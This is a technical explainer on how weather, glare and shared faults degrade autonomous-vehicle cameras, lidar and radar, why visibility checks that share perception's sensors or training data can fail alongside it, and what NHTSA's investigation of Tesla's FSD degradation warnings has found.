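Moving vehicles add spray, which a stationary test site cannot reproduce. Tyres throw up a plume of water and dirt that can hide the vehicle ahead from cameras, return false echoes to lidars and coat every forward-facing sensor cover. Spray can continue long after the rain has stopped, when a rain gauge would read zero.

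### A controlled test of radar, lidar and camera

Outdoors, rain, light and wet surfaces change together. To separate their effects, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues used an indoor hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, where they could control the weather (*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, 2023). A white compact SUV drove towards a fixed radar, lidar and camera from 20 metres away at 15 to 20 km/h. The researchers repeated this in dry air, light rain (16 mm/h), heavy rain (98 mm/h) and fog with a visibility of about 8 metres, both in daylight conditions and in complete darkness.

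The indoor system's nominal rain rates could be inaccurate. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) cites measurements at the same research centre's outdoor rain rig, a different system, where a nominal 50 mm/h averaged about 31 mm/h.

The radar detected the car with many points in every condition, though with the fewest in heavy rain. Raindrops produced false detections up to about 5 metres away in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain. The lidar lost much more, with the number of ground points ahead of it falling from about 14,000 in dry air to 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. The fog reflected many of the pulses back before they reached the ground, and puddles deflected others.

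For the camera, the researchers used a standard object detector trained on road images. In daylight, fog reduced its confidence sharply except when the car was close. In the dark it often missed the car, even though nearly half of its training images showed night scenes.

The researchers measured contrast as the spread of pixel brightness over the whole image and found it highest in bright fog, higher even than in the dry hall. A domain check that looked for low overall contrast, an obvious way to detect dense fog, would have rated these frames the best in the test. Sharpness was a better signal in daylight, where fog produced the blurriest images, but images taken in the dark were even blurrier.

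Sezgin and colleagues then built a monitor that rates each sensor's data as good, moderate or poor. It uses measures that the weather disturbs, such as image sharpness, the density and intensity of lidar points, and the size of the clusters that rain forms in radar data. During development, the researchers derived the correct ratings from sensor data on the test car. They sorted the number of radar detections on the car, the spread of the lidar points on it, and the camera detector's confidence and accuracy each into the three classes.

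The monitor links measures to ratings through fuzzy logic, which uses degrees, such as "rather blurred", instead of sharp cut-offs. The researchers chose this over a neural network because engineers can inspect the rules. A genetic algorithm tuned the rules by repeatedly varying candidates and keeping the better ones. The lidar and radar each have a separate set of rules for every two metres of distance.

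The researchers illustrate the monitor with examples and give no miss rate. In fog, it correctly rated lidar data as good at close range and worse further out. It also rated a daytime camera frame in fog as good, and the object detector had placed an accurate box around the car. But a monitor of present sensor performance can be right about the object in front of it and still be a poor domain check. Visibility was 8 metres, which is outside any plausible domain for road traffic, and the camera's rating has no distance bands, so it would not reveal that a second car further back had vanished.

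### Glare

Each camera pixel can register only a limited amount of light. When direct or reflected sunlight exceeds that limit, the pixels saturate and the camera loses all detail in that part of the image.

Flare lowers contrast even in parts of the image that are not saturated. Sunlight reflects between the lens elements and scatters off dirt and scratches on the windscreen, adding a veil of light to those areas. If a car has a brightness of 150 and the road 100, the contrast is 50%. A veil that adds 300 to both lowers it to 12.5%. Fog has a similar effect, but the veil from flare doesn't thicken with distance, so it affects near and far objects alike.

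Automatic exposure can worsen the problem. The camera may shorten its exposure to avoid saturating the bright area, which leaves a pedestrian in the shade almost black, or lengthen it for the shade and saturate more of the sky. On the foggy morning in August 2022, Smith and colleagues recorded that the camera overexposed the white parts of its test target as the light changed after sunrise, and the sharpness readings became unstable.

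Sunlight also contains the wavelengths that lidars use, so it adds noise in the detector that can hide weak echoes or be mistaken for real ones. Ordinary daylight did not measurably change the strength of the echoes for the three lidars on the German airfield. With the sun in view, two of them reported false points in its direction, at distances spread over their whole range, while the third was unaffected. In one recording, 90% of the false points lay within 3 degrees of the sun's centre. At 100 metres, that cone is about 10 metres wide, or roughly three lanes. A low sun straight ahead can therefore disturb the camera and some lidars over the same stretch of road. Sunlight reflected from a parked car had a similar effect on the same two lidars.

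Glare does not affect radar. A thermal camera may show the sun as a small hot spot, but the sun is much weaker at thermal wavelengths than in visible light, and oncoming headlights have little effect on the camera.

### Coupling factors beyond the air

Sensors with very different wavelengths can still share a bracket, a clock or a layer of mud. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify the ways in which cameras, lidars and radars degrade by root cause. They use "fault" broadly enough to include weather, and sort the causes into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Several entries can reach all three kinds of sensor:

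- rain, snow, ice, mud or insects on the covers
- corroded seals that let water into the housings
- vibration that shifts the sensors relative to one another
- late or wrongly ordered data, and crashed drivers that stop the data altogether

Systems that combine sensors often assume that the sensors degrade independently and their measurements agree. Possenti and colleagues consider this reasonable for an isolated condition, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distance. The assumption can fail for calibration faults, where every sensor still appears healthy but they disagree about where the car ahead is. Timing faults are similar, since at 30 m/s, data that arrive 0.4 seconds late make a stationary car appear 12 metres further away than it is. A domain check based on image quality would not detect either fault.

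Compound faults, which Possenti and colleagues call synergistic, combine two causes that may each be tolerable alone. A small crack in a lens lets moisture in, and the condensation scatters light in complicated patterns. In fog, a lidar with an unsteady scanning mechanism can develop shifting blind spots that resemble ordinary variation in the scene. Fog can also make a slight misalignment between camera and lidar more serious, because it leaves the two sensors with fewer clear features in common.

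Sensor wear can reduce the margin between the alarm threshold and the point where perception fails. If a lidar's laser has weakened with age, perception will fail in thinner fog than when the lidar was new. A visibility threshold that was safe for the new lidar may then be too low, even if the visibility estimate is perfect.

The taxonomy works best as a checklist of where two functions might fail together, and it includes no estimate of how often they do. Its compound faults were derived by combining single ones, and nobody has calibrated the severity levels of the 94 simulated faults released with it against damaged sensors.

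### Which sensors share which cause

The table rates how much each condition degrades each kind of sensor. If a row has two "strong" entries, that condition is a possible common cause of failure when the domain check uses one of those sensors and task perception uses the other. Fog in the air and glare have little effect on radar, but very heavy rain degrades every kind of sensor. Whether adding radar restores independence depends on more than these physical effects. The ratings for thermal cameras and for lidar at 1,550 nanometres are based more on physics than on the measurements above.

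| Condition | Camera | Lidar (905 and 1,550 nm) | 77 GHz radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog in the air | Strong | Strong | None | Strong |
| Rain in the air, about 10 mm/h | Weak | Weak, but strong in one experiment | Weak | Weak |
| Rain in the air, about 100 mm/h | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Drops or a film of water on the cover | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
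| Mud, snow or ice on the cover | Strong | Strong | Weak to strong, depending on thickness | Strong |
| Low sun in the field of view | Strong | None to strong, depending on the model | None | Weak |
| Late data from a shared timing fault | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

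## Checks that read the same sensors as perception

A domain check that uses the perception camera can be affected by anything that degrades that camera, from fog to a cracked lens. The design is still attractive because the camera is already on the vehicle and points at the right stretch of road. What the check computes from the data determines whether a shared cause defeats it. Checks that share perception's sensors can estimate visibility from image contrast, classify the weather, score the perception network's output, or count lidar returns.

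### Visibility from image contrast

Engineers have used ordinary cameras as visibility meters for some time. *Different Timescales, Different Signals* (2026), a study of a long-term webcam network, cites work by Hautière, Tarel and colleagues on detecting fog and estimating visibility with a camera on board a vehicle. One way to do this applies the fog formula *I* = *J*·*t* + *A*·(1 − *t*) to the road surface. On a flat road, each row of the image shows the road at a known distance, *d* = *λ*/*u*. Here *u* is the number of rows below the horizon, and *λ* is the height of the camera multiplied by its focal length in pixels. The formula then becomes

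*I*(*u*) = *A* + (*J* − *A*)·exp(−*βλ*/*u*)

Brightness follows an S-shaped curve up the image, from that of the road at the bottom to that of the fog. Setting the second derivative to zero puts the steepest point at *u* = *βλ*/2, which is a distance of 2/*β*. Visibility at the 2% threshold is about 3.9/*β*, nearly twice that distance. The check finds the row of the steepest point, converts it to a visibility in metres and compares the result with the domain limit. It does not require the brightness of either the road or the fog.

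A camera 1.3 metres above the road, with an image 1,920 pixels and 60 degrees wide, has a *λ* of about 2,160. At a visibility of 150 metres, the steepest point is 77 metres ahead and only 28 rows below the horizon. If braking tips the camera by a third of a degree, the check places the horizon 10 rows too low and overestimates the visibility. An alarm set for 150 metres then sounds only when visibility has fallen to about 111 metres. That error is harmless for a vehicle whose perception works down to 80 metres, since the overestimate shrinks to about 23% in fog that thick.

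Glare is a more serious problem for this check. Flare adds roughly the same brightness to every row, which does not move the steepest point. The check can therefore correctly measure the air as clear while low sun washes out a pedestrian. A check on overall contrast might catch this, but when Sezgin and colleagues measured overall contrast in their test hall, it was highest in bright fog.

The method also assumes daylight, uniform fog and an unobstructed view of the road. At night the fog has no daylight to scatter, so the road beyond the headlights looks black with or without fog. A fog bank that starts 100 metres ahead is not uniform, and a lorry in front can cover the image rows that the check needs. Raising an alarm when the check finds no curve does not work well either, because a clear day also produces no curve.

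### Weather classifiers

A classifier replaces the optics with examples. People label a collection of images as clear, foggy, rainy and so on, and a network learns to assign each label a probability. The check raises an alarm when an excluded label stays probable for several frames. Such a network can pick up cues that nobody would think to write down as a rule, such as halos around street lamps. (Tesla's degraded-visibility detection, which US regulators have investigated, also works from the car's own cameras.)

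The labels limit what the network can learn. Someone who labels a whole image will probably call it "clear" if the nearby road is sharp, even if thin haze hides a car 150 metres away. If the only labels are "clear", "fog", "rain" and "snow", an image of dust at night must get one of them, and "clear" may well fit best. The labels also don't record distance, so engineers can't directly convert a limit of 150 metres into a probability threshold.

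*Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* (2026) describes weather classification from street-level images as underexplored. Many of the available datasets contain other kinds of scene or artificially altered images, and classifiers trained on them do poorly on real roads. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) wanted a weather label at runtime so that they could adjust an object detector's threshold for each condition, but their camera-only estimators "did not isolate fog". This is one team's experience, reported without an error rate, but a domain check would need the label most in fog.

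### Scores from the perception network

An object detector gives each box it draws a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a check can monitor these scores for drops or fluctuations. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) does this in simulation, using the mean and spread of the predicted probability for a stop sign to show when perception has become unreliable in extreme weather. The experimenters knew that there was a stop sign, but a vehicle on the road that has missed the sign has no score to monitor.

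Taylor and colleagues write that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". If each box has a calibrated probability *p* of being a real object, the expected number of false detections in a frame is the sum of 1 − *p* over all the boxes, which the vehicle can compute without ground truth. No similar sum exists for missed objects, because they have no box and so no *p*. Even with the detector's score threshold lowered to 0.001, between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box. A threshold chosen to keep misses within 20% on clear days missed 28–36% at night.

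Good calibration doesn't protect against missed objects. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. They measured calibration by grouping detections with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its detections that were correct. For the smallest detector, the average gap was 0.016 in clear daylight and 0.014 at night, so its scores were slightly better calibrated at night. But the share of buses it found fell from 49% in clear daylight to 9% at night (5 of 57). The calibration measure covers only the detections a network makes, so it left out the 52 buses that the detector missed.

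The clear and night images come from different collections, so they differ in more than darkness. In the same comparison, fog reduced the detectors' accuracy by at most 3%, which is a problem for anyone who uses a weather label as a proxy for perception failure.

Internal-state monitors measure how unfamiliar the input is. The monitor that Dario and colleagues built takes one set of values for each predicted box, so it has nothing to compare when the detector predicts no box for a runway. An empty result is itself a warning on a landing approach, where there has to be a runway, but it is normal on a road. Scoring the whole image avoids the dependence on boxes, but a car that has faded out of the image leaves what looks like an empty road, which is one of the most familiar scenes in any driving dataset.

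### Statistics of lidar returns

Lidar checks usually start from a clear-weather baseline. They count the points on the ground ahead, measure the strength of those echoes, and look for isolated points close to the sensor, which suggest droplets or snowflakes. Dense fog changes all three measurements considerably.

A moderate loss of range is harder to detect because a missing echo has several possible causes. The beam may have gone into open space, the fog may have absorbed it, or a wet, dark car may have deflected it. Most points in a frame lie close to the vehicle, so losing the distant ones barely changes the point count. The count also changes whenever the vehicle leaves a street lined with buildings for open country. Wet surfaces can even raise the count as fog thickens, as when the lidar target at the English test site returned the most points in the thickest fog.

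Simple thresholds on these counts are hard to set. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) discusses a monitor that looks for obstacles in falling snow by counting nearby lidar points. If the monitor ignores these points until they make up 10% of the frame, it will miss a motorcycle that covers less than that, but if it reacts to fewer, it will brake for snowflakes.

### How often the checks miss failures

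In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues also tested the image-statistics and internal-state monitors on kinds of damage other than fog, using 2,212 images. The table shows some of their results, restated as shares of the detector's failures.

| Damage to the image | Detector wrong | Failures missed, image statistics | Failures missed, internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
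| Brightening, light | 28% | 15% | 77% |
| Brightening, heavy | 61% | 0% | 66% |
| Defocus, light | 25% | 70% | 78% |
| Defocus, medium | 42% | 0% | 78% |
| Frosted blur, light | 27% | 81% | 82% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 85% | 84% |
| Frosted blur, heavy | 41% | 30% | 80% |
| Noise, light | 32% | 0% | 88% |
| Noise, heavy | 82% | 0% | 94% |

When frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, increased from the light to the medium level, the detector's failures rose from 27% to 39% of images, but the image-statistics monitor became slightly less likely to catch them. This is probably because the blur shuffles neighbouring pixels, which destroys detail without changing the average brightness or saturation. Ice or condensation on a windscreen might have a similar effect. The internal-state monitor did worst under noise, where it missed 94% of failures at a level that made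 the detector wrong on four images in five.

The brightening is a poor imitation of glare, since it affects the whole picture evenly and has no bright disc or streaks. All the damage is synthetic, and a runway seen from the air is a simpler scene than a street. *FogDrive* would allow a closer test for road vehicles, because it contains the same simulated scenes in clear air and three densities of fog. A tester could pick out the foggy frames in which a detector misses a car that it found in clear air, and count how many of those frames a monitor accepts.

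These results also show that overall accuracy reveals little about how well a monitor catches failures. On the undamaged images, the internal-state monitor correctly accepted or rejected detections 77% of the time but missed 80% of the failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right 80% of the time. Accuracy becomes more misleading as failures become rarer. If perception fails in one frame in a thousand, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate but has a conditional miss rate of 100%.

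### The fuzzy-rule monitor

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that engineers can read. Its input is a short description of the conditions: weather, road type, time of day, and measures of the image such as brightness, contrast and blur. The monitor groups similar descriptions into "dataclouds", each with a typical example at its centre. An image's degree of membership in a datacloud falls with its distance from the centre. Each datacloud has a rule that predicts whether the object detector will miss something.

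The researchers trained the monitor on 6,127 road images and obtained ten dataclouds. Two of them predicted unreliable perception, one centred on a very dark city street at night and the other on an overcast city street by day. They wrote an operational design domain that excluded both and tested the monitor on the 87% of 2,626 further images that fell inside that domain.

The fuzzy monitor's rules are a useful description of where a detector struggles, and engineers can put them straight into a safety case. But the monitor did badly at runtime. It missed about 96% of the images on which the detector had overlooked an object, compared with 49% for a monitor that guessed at random. These percentages are approximate because the published totals of faulty images differ somewhat from monitor to monitor. When the test counted only hazardous misses, meaning an overlooked car in the vehicle's path,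 the fuzzy monitor caught none of roughly 11. It raised few false alarms, on about 1% of images in the first test and 3% in the second. A neural-network monitor caught most of the hazardous misses but also rejected 77% of the images without cause.

Salvi and colleagues attribute the small safety gain to the domain, which had already excluded the unreliable conditions and left the monitor little to do. This explanation is hard to accept for the first test, since the detector still missed something on about 40% of the images inside the domain. The test also favored the monitor by using weather labels from the dataset's human annotators, whereas a vehicle would have to get them from a classifier that fog can mislead. The experiment therefore leaves out the shared cause and provides little evidence of how the monitor would perform with it.

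### The case for sharing sensors

The best argument for a same-sensor check is that it measures what safety depends on, which is whether the camera, behind its own windscreen, can pick out a car at the required distance. A smear on the glass or sun in the lens shows up in that camera's image, but a fog meter on the bumper detects neither. Fog is also easier to recognise in an image than a car obscured by it.

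*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) gives a different argument, based on resources, for having a monitor share some or all of its sensors and software with the main system. A monitor that examines the vehicle's planned path for several seconds ahead needs a model of the surroundings nearly as good as the planner's. If conventional software builds the monitor's model, the model will be less accurate and cause false alarms. If machine learning builds it, the monitor will be as hard to assure as the system it monitors, and this second learned system would get fewer resources than the main one. The paper therefore proposes that engineers concentrate on making a single shared model trustworthy.

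This argument covers only monitors of plans, a limit that later accounts tend to leave out. For checking whether a vehicle is inside its operational design domain, Jha and colleagues endorse an independent monitor with its own sensing. They reason that the domain check performs a different function from the main system, so conventional software may be good enough for it. This seems right, and it means the resource argument is a poor defence of same-sensor domain checks. The case for them is that the camera is affected by its own windscreen, lens and lighting.

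Model-centred assurance, the approach proposed for the shared model, uses that model of the vehicle's surroundings to predict what each sensor will report next. Small prediction errors confirm the model, and large ones trigger an investigation. If a car that the vehicle has been tracking vanishes into a fog bank, the prediction fails and the system is warned. In steady fog, a car that has never been detected is missing from the model, so the system predicts an empty road, the sensor readings match, and there is no warning.

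Jha and colleagues describe this problem using a system that can't detect red cars and gets no evidence that its model is wrong until it hits one. They say developers must remove such systemic faults before release, and suggest a few million miles of simulated driving with some rain and fog added. This is a sensible way to find a colour the network can't detect, but it works less well for fog, because every camera fails in fog of some density and development can't remove that fault. The vehicle has to detect how dense the fog is, so it still needs a domain check. The paper is purely conceptual and doesn't measure how often the scheme would catch the onset of fog.

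### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Jackson and colleagues want a runtime monitor to be verifiable (simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing), tolerant (intervening only when the vehicle would otherwise be at risk), and sensitive (protecting the vehicle across a wide range of typical conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor with its own perception cannot have all three properties. Software that can tell a snowflake from a motorcycle is too complex to verify, and a simple rule will either brake for the snow or ignore the motorcycle.

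They are right to write only that this "seems" to be so, because it is an argument from experience with obstacle detection, and one good simple algorithm would refute it. The argument also doesn't transfer directly to a domain check, which doesn't have to find obstacles such as motorcycles. The image-statistics monitor in the runway experiment compares four numbers with fixed ranges, so verifying its code would be easy. In heavy fog it caught almost every failure by rejecting nearly everything. That makes it intolerant by Jackson and colleagues' definition, but not if the operational design domain excludes fog. A domain check is allowed to be more cautious than an obstacle monitor, and in heavy fog this is enough to give it all three properties.

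In light fog, the same monitor missed most of the failures and still rejected many good images. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Engineers can add special tests for conditions in which the main function is weak, but *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* warns that each addition makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify. Even a proof that the program computes brightness correctly would not establish that brightness is a good guide to visibility in backlit haze.

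Jackson and colleagues propose that the complex software find the evidence and a simple monitor check it. Before driving on, the main system submits a certificate, a selection of lidar points that the sensor has signed to prevent tampering. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are too small to hide an obstacle above a set size. The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system's part, and the researchers verified it by hand. They tested it on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti to simulate snow. When they made the main system wrongly discard the points on thin cables, which represented fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate because of the resulting gap.

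This handles masked degradation well because the monitor treats missing data as missing evidence. If fog blocks the echo from a car, it leaves a hole in the point cloud, and the monitor does not let the vehicle proceed. However, a signature proves only that a point came from the lidar, not that there was a surface at that distance. Two of the lidars on the German airfield reported false points at all distances when the sun was in view, and such points could fill a hole. The monitor could also stop a vehicle with a clear path, because some beams on an open road may hit nothing within range.

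A domain check could use the same idea. Perception would identify a road sign or lane marking 160 metres ahead, the lidar or a map would supply the distance, and a few lines of code would confirm that the contrast of the sign or marking exceeds a minimum. Without such a feature, the vehicle would have no proof of visibility and would have to slow down. Developers would need to measure how often ordinary roads have a suitable feature.

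### Coupling through training data

Two networks trained on the same images can fail together even when the sensor is undamaged. For example, the operational design domain might exclude snow-covered roads, while the training set comes from a region where snow is rare. On a sunny morning after a snowfall, the camera delivers a sharp, well-lit picture. The training set contained no lane markings under snow, so the perception network puts the lane in the wrong place. A weather classifier trained on the same set has learned to label scenes with blue sky and strong shadows as "clear", so the check raises no alarm.

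Shared labels have a similar effect. If annotators cannot make out a distant car in haze, they draw no box, and the perception network learns to treat such patches as background. A monitor trained on the same labels to predict perception's mistakes then learns that reporting nothing there was correct. The same happens in good weather with objects that annotators regularly overlook or are instructed to skip, such as those below a certain size.

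A monitor trained on the same images as the perception network also has few failures to learn from, because the network has been fitted to those images and makes few mistakes on them. Salvi and colleagues note that their monitor can learn from validation or test images instead. This avoids the problem, but it doesn't help with conditions that are missing from the whole dataset.

Such a gap also causes tests to understate the monitor's miss rate. Suppose perception fails in 1,000 frames of clear-weather driving. In 600 of them, the training set covers that kind of scene, and the monitor catches 90% of the failures. In the other 400, the training set doesn't, and the monitor catches 10%. The monitor misses 60 failures in the first group and 360 in the second, or 42% overall. But if the developers test it on images held back from the same collection, those images include no scenes like the 400,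 and the measured miss rate is 10%.

Unfamiliarity scores are meant to exploit this weakness, since a scene that the training set lacks should look unfamiliar. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea in a test vehicle. An anomaly monitor looks for objects unlike those in the perception models' training data and, when it finds one, switches the vehicle to a simpler lidar method that fits rectangles and cylinders to clusters of points. This could help with an overturned lorry or an animal on the road. But if haze removes a car from the image, the monitor has no unfamiliar object to detect, because the remaining scene is an ordinary road. A second monitor compares several perception models and discards any whose output differs from the rest. If all the models were trained on the same labels, they may all report that the road is empty.

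Developers can reduce this dependence without adding a sensor to the production vehicle. A test car with radar and a visibility meter can record the positions of other vehicles and the thickness of the fog, and these records can replace the labels that people drew from the camera image. The monitor then learns from failures that people could not see in the image. In service it still has to recognise these failures from the camera alone, so better labels will not help where haze leaves no trace in the image.

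## The US investigation of Tesla's degraded-visibility warnings

The best-documented crashes in which perception failed together with a check that relied on the same sensors involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that the driver must supervise at all times. FSD detects the road and other vehicles using only cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it developed a "degradation detection system" and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and alert the driver.

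That makes it a kind of domain check, although Tesla has publicly stated no weather limit for it to enforce. The company has written that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". The software therefore has to judge from the camera images alone whether they are good enough to drive by.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. Four such reports led it to open a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. In all four crashes, FSD was engaged while conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility, according to FOX Business' *Feds investigating the safety of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' feature*. Notebookcheck reports that the crashes happened in Rimrock, Arizona, where a Model Y killed a pedestrian in November 2023; Nipton, California; Red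 Mills, Virginia; and Collinsville, Ohio.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the case, described the alleged problem broadly as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, shifted the focus from the car's behaviour in reduced visibility to its degradation detection system, describing the alleged problem as that system's failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

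On the same day, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, in a second paper with the same title. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, because NHTSA had added newer model years. The crash count had risen to nine, with one death and one injury, and NHTSA planned to analyse six more incidents that might be related. An engineering analysis must come before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). NHTSA can also close the case after the analysis.

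### The findings

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again failed to detect the degraded state, alerted the driver too late to react, or both. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

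The finding about lead vehicles is the important one for common-cause failure, because it puts a perception failure and a failed check in the same crash. It applies to the additional crashes, and NHTSA doesn't give their number. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* extends it to the whole set, which goes further than NHTSA did. (In the Rimrock crash the car hit a pedestrian.)

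The findings don't establish why the check failed. Glare or dust may have distorted the check's own reading of the scene, which would be the clearest case of the circularity problem. The software may instead have registered the poor visibility but had an alarm threshold too lax to trigger a warning. Or the car may have entered the fog or dust too quickly for any onboard check to help. The respective remedies would be another source of information, a stricter threshold, and a lower speed. NHTSA's "and/or" covers both missing and late alerts, so the public papers don't show how many of the nine crashes had no alert at all. The difference may matter little to the driver, because an alert in the last second or two leaves too little time to stop from motorway speed.

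### Tesla's updates and its case for cameras

Tesla reported the fatal Rimrock crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA doesn't explain what "affected" means. It could mean an earlier alert, not necessarily an avoided crash. The public documents don't give Tesla's reasons for leaving out the other six.

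The old software had failed to prevent these nine crashes, so they were probably harder cases than the average foggy drive, and three in nine is not the new software's overall success rate. The number still isn't encouraging, and NHTSA extended its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

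Tesla has also announced a change to how it handles the cameras' data. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, according to NHTSA's summary of the claim, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA's papers include no public technical description of it. Cameras usually process the sensor's readings into a picture that suits human eyes, which loses some detail in the brightest and darkest areas. If photon-counting means that the network uses the raw readings, it could keep that detail, but it could not restore saturated pixels and would help less with the contrast lost in fog or dust. Tesla's claim is therefore plausible for some kinds of glare but doesn't address the other conditions in the investigation.

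Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended using only cameras, arguing that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful signal, though he conceded that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Tesla claims that FSD version 15, released to early users in November 2026, cut critical driver interventions 25-fold. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gave no baseline for this figure. Overall interventions could also fall sharply without any change in how FSD handles fog.

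### What NHTSA still did not know

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is a useful list of what an outsider would need in order to judge a same-sensor check, and it shows how much of this NHTSA was still seeking after 20 months. Several of the requests bear directly on the explanations above:

| What NHTSA asked for | What the answer would help to settle |
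|---|---|
| Reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise | Whether perception also fails in them |
| Time from an obscured view to its recognition, and from recognition to an alert | Whether the check is silent or late |
| Greatest detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Where perception begins to fail |
| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the failsafe classifiers' data | Whether training covered the crash conditions |
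| The classifiers' thresholds and counts of right and wrong decisions | How often they miss poor visibility in Tesla's tests |
| Changes since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and needless braking, with any trade-offs | Whether fewer false alarms led to more missed ones |

The "failsafe classifiers" are two pieces of software that NHTSA calls the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. NHTSA asks for their training sets, so both are presumably learned, and they could share training-data gaps as well as cameras with FSD's perception. The error counts would be the most informative answer for an outsider, but they might give only the overall miss rate for fog and not the conditional miss rate.

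NHTSA also asks whether Tesla changed the classifiers' thresholds because of photon-counting. If Tesla believes its cameras now cope with glare, it has a reason to let the classifiers tolerate more of it. That would be safe if photon-counting works in every kind of glare the car meets, but it would remove safety margin in any kind where photon-counting fails.

Request 4 concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The agency wants the related emails, test records and safety assessments. The document is not public. Electrek has guessed at its contents, but only from the title, which isn't evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

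Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon-counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms. The August deadline still applied to the requests about unrecognisable conditions and the classifiers' errors. No reply from Tesla, recall or final finding appears to have become public by early December 2026. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep parts of its answers confidential, so the error counts might never be published.

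### A warning addressed to a person

FSD's degradation alert goes to a driver who is already supposed to be watching the road. If the system's visibility check misses fog, an attentive driver can still see it, slow down and take over, whereas a driverless taxi would have no protection.

The driver is not a fully independent backup, though. Like the forward cameras, human eyes use visible light and look through the windscreen, so low sun can dazzle both at once. The driver may also take the absence of an alert to mean that FSD can cope. In its July letter, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had exceeded FSD's ability, or that they were responsible for intervening. Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, had raised a similar concern with Tesla in 2025, questioning whether a planned feature would encourage drivers to rely too heavily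 on the system.

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has also asked for any studies of how this affected drivers. The quieter alert may annoy drivers less, but they can more easily miss it when the system has correctly detected poor visibility. The agency also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. Drivers who believe that claim have little reason to take over when they can't see the road.

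### The limits of crash reports

The additional crashes in Tesla's responses are good evidence that joint failure happens on real roads, in conditions that NHTSA describes as relatively common, but they can't show how often it happens. Nobody files a crash report when an alert arrives in time and the driver brakes. Nine crashes without a timely alert could come from a fleet whose check misses 1% of perception failures or from one whose check misses half of them, depending on how often perception fails and how often drivers avoid a crash without a timely alert. Estimating the conditional miss rate also requires data from drives that didn't end in a crash.

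NHTSA's definitions also limit which crashes are counted. A crash counts only if FSD was engaged at some point in the 15 seconds before impact, which excludes a car that handed control to the driver half a minute before crashing. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car "cannot clear", such as dust. It treats ordinary rain and darkness as conditions that wipers and headlights may clear, so the nine crashes are a poor guide to how the check handles either.

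Some qualifying crashes are probably missing. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency was already auditing Tesla's crash reports, and its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) cites numerous reports filed several months or more after the crash. A letter from Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, in which case Tesla's automated reporting receives nothing. Redactions also limit what outsiders can learn from the reports that do arrive, a problem that Hill and Parkinson raise about the federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026).

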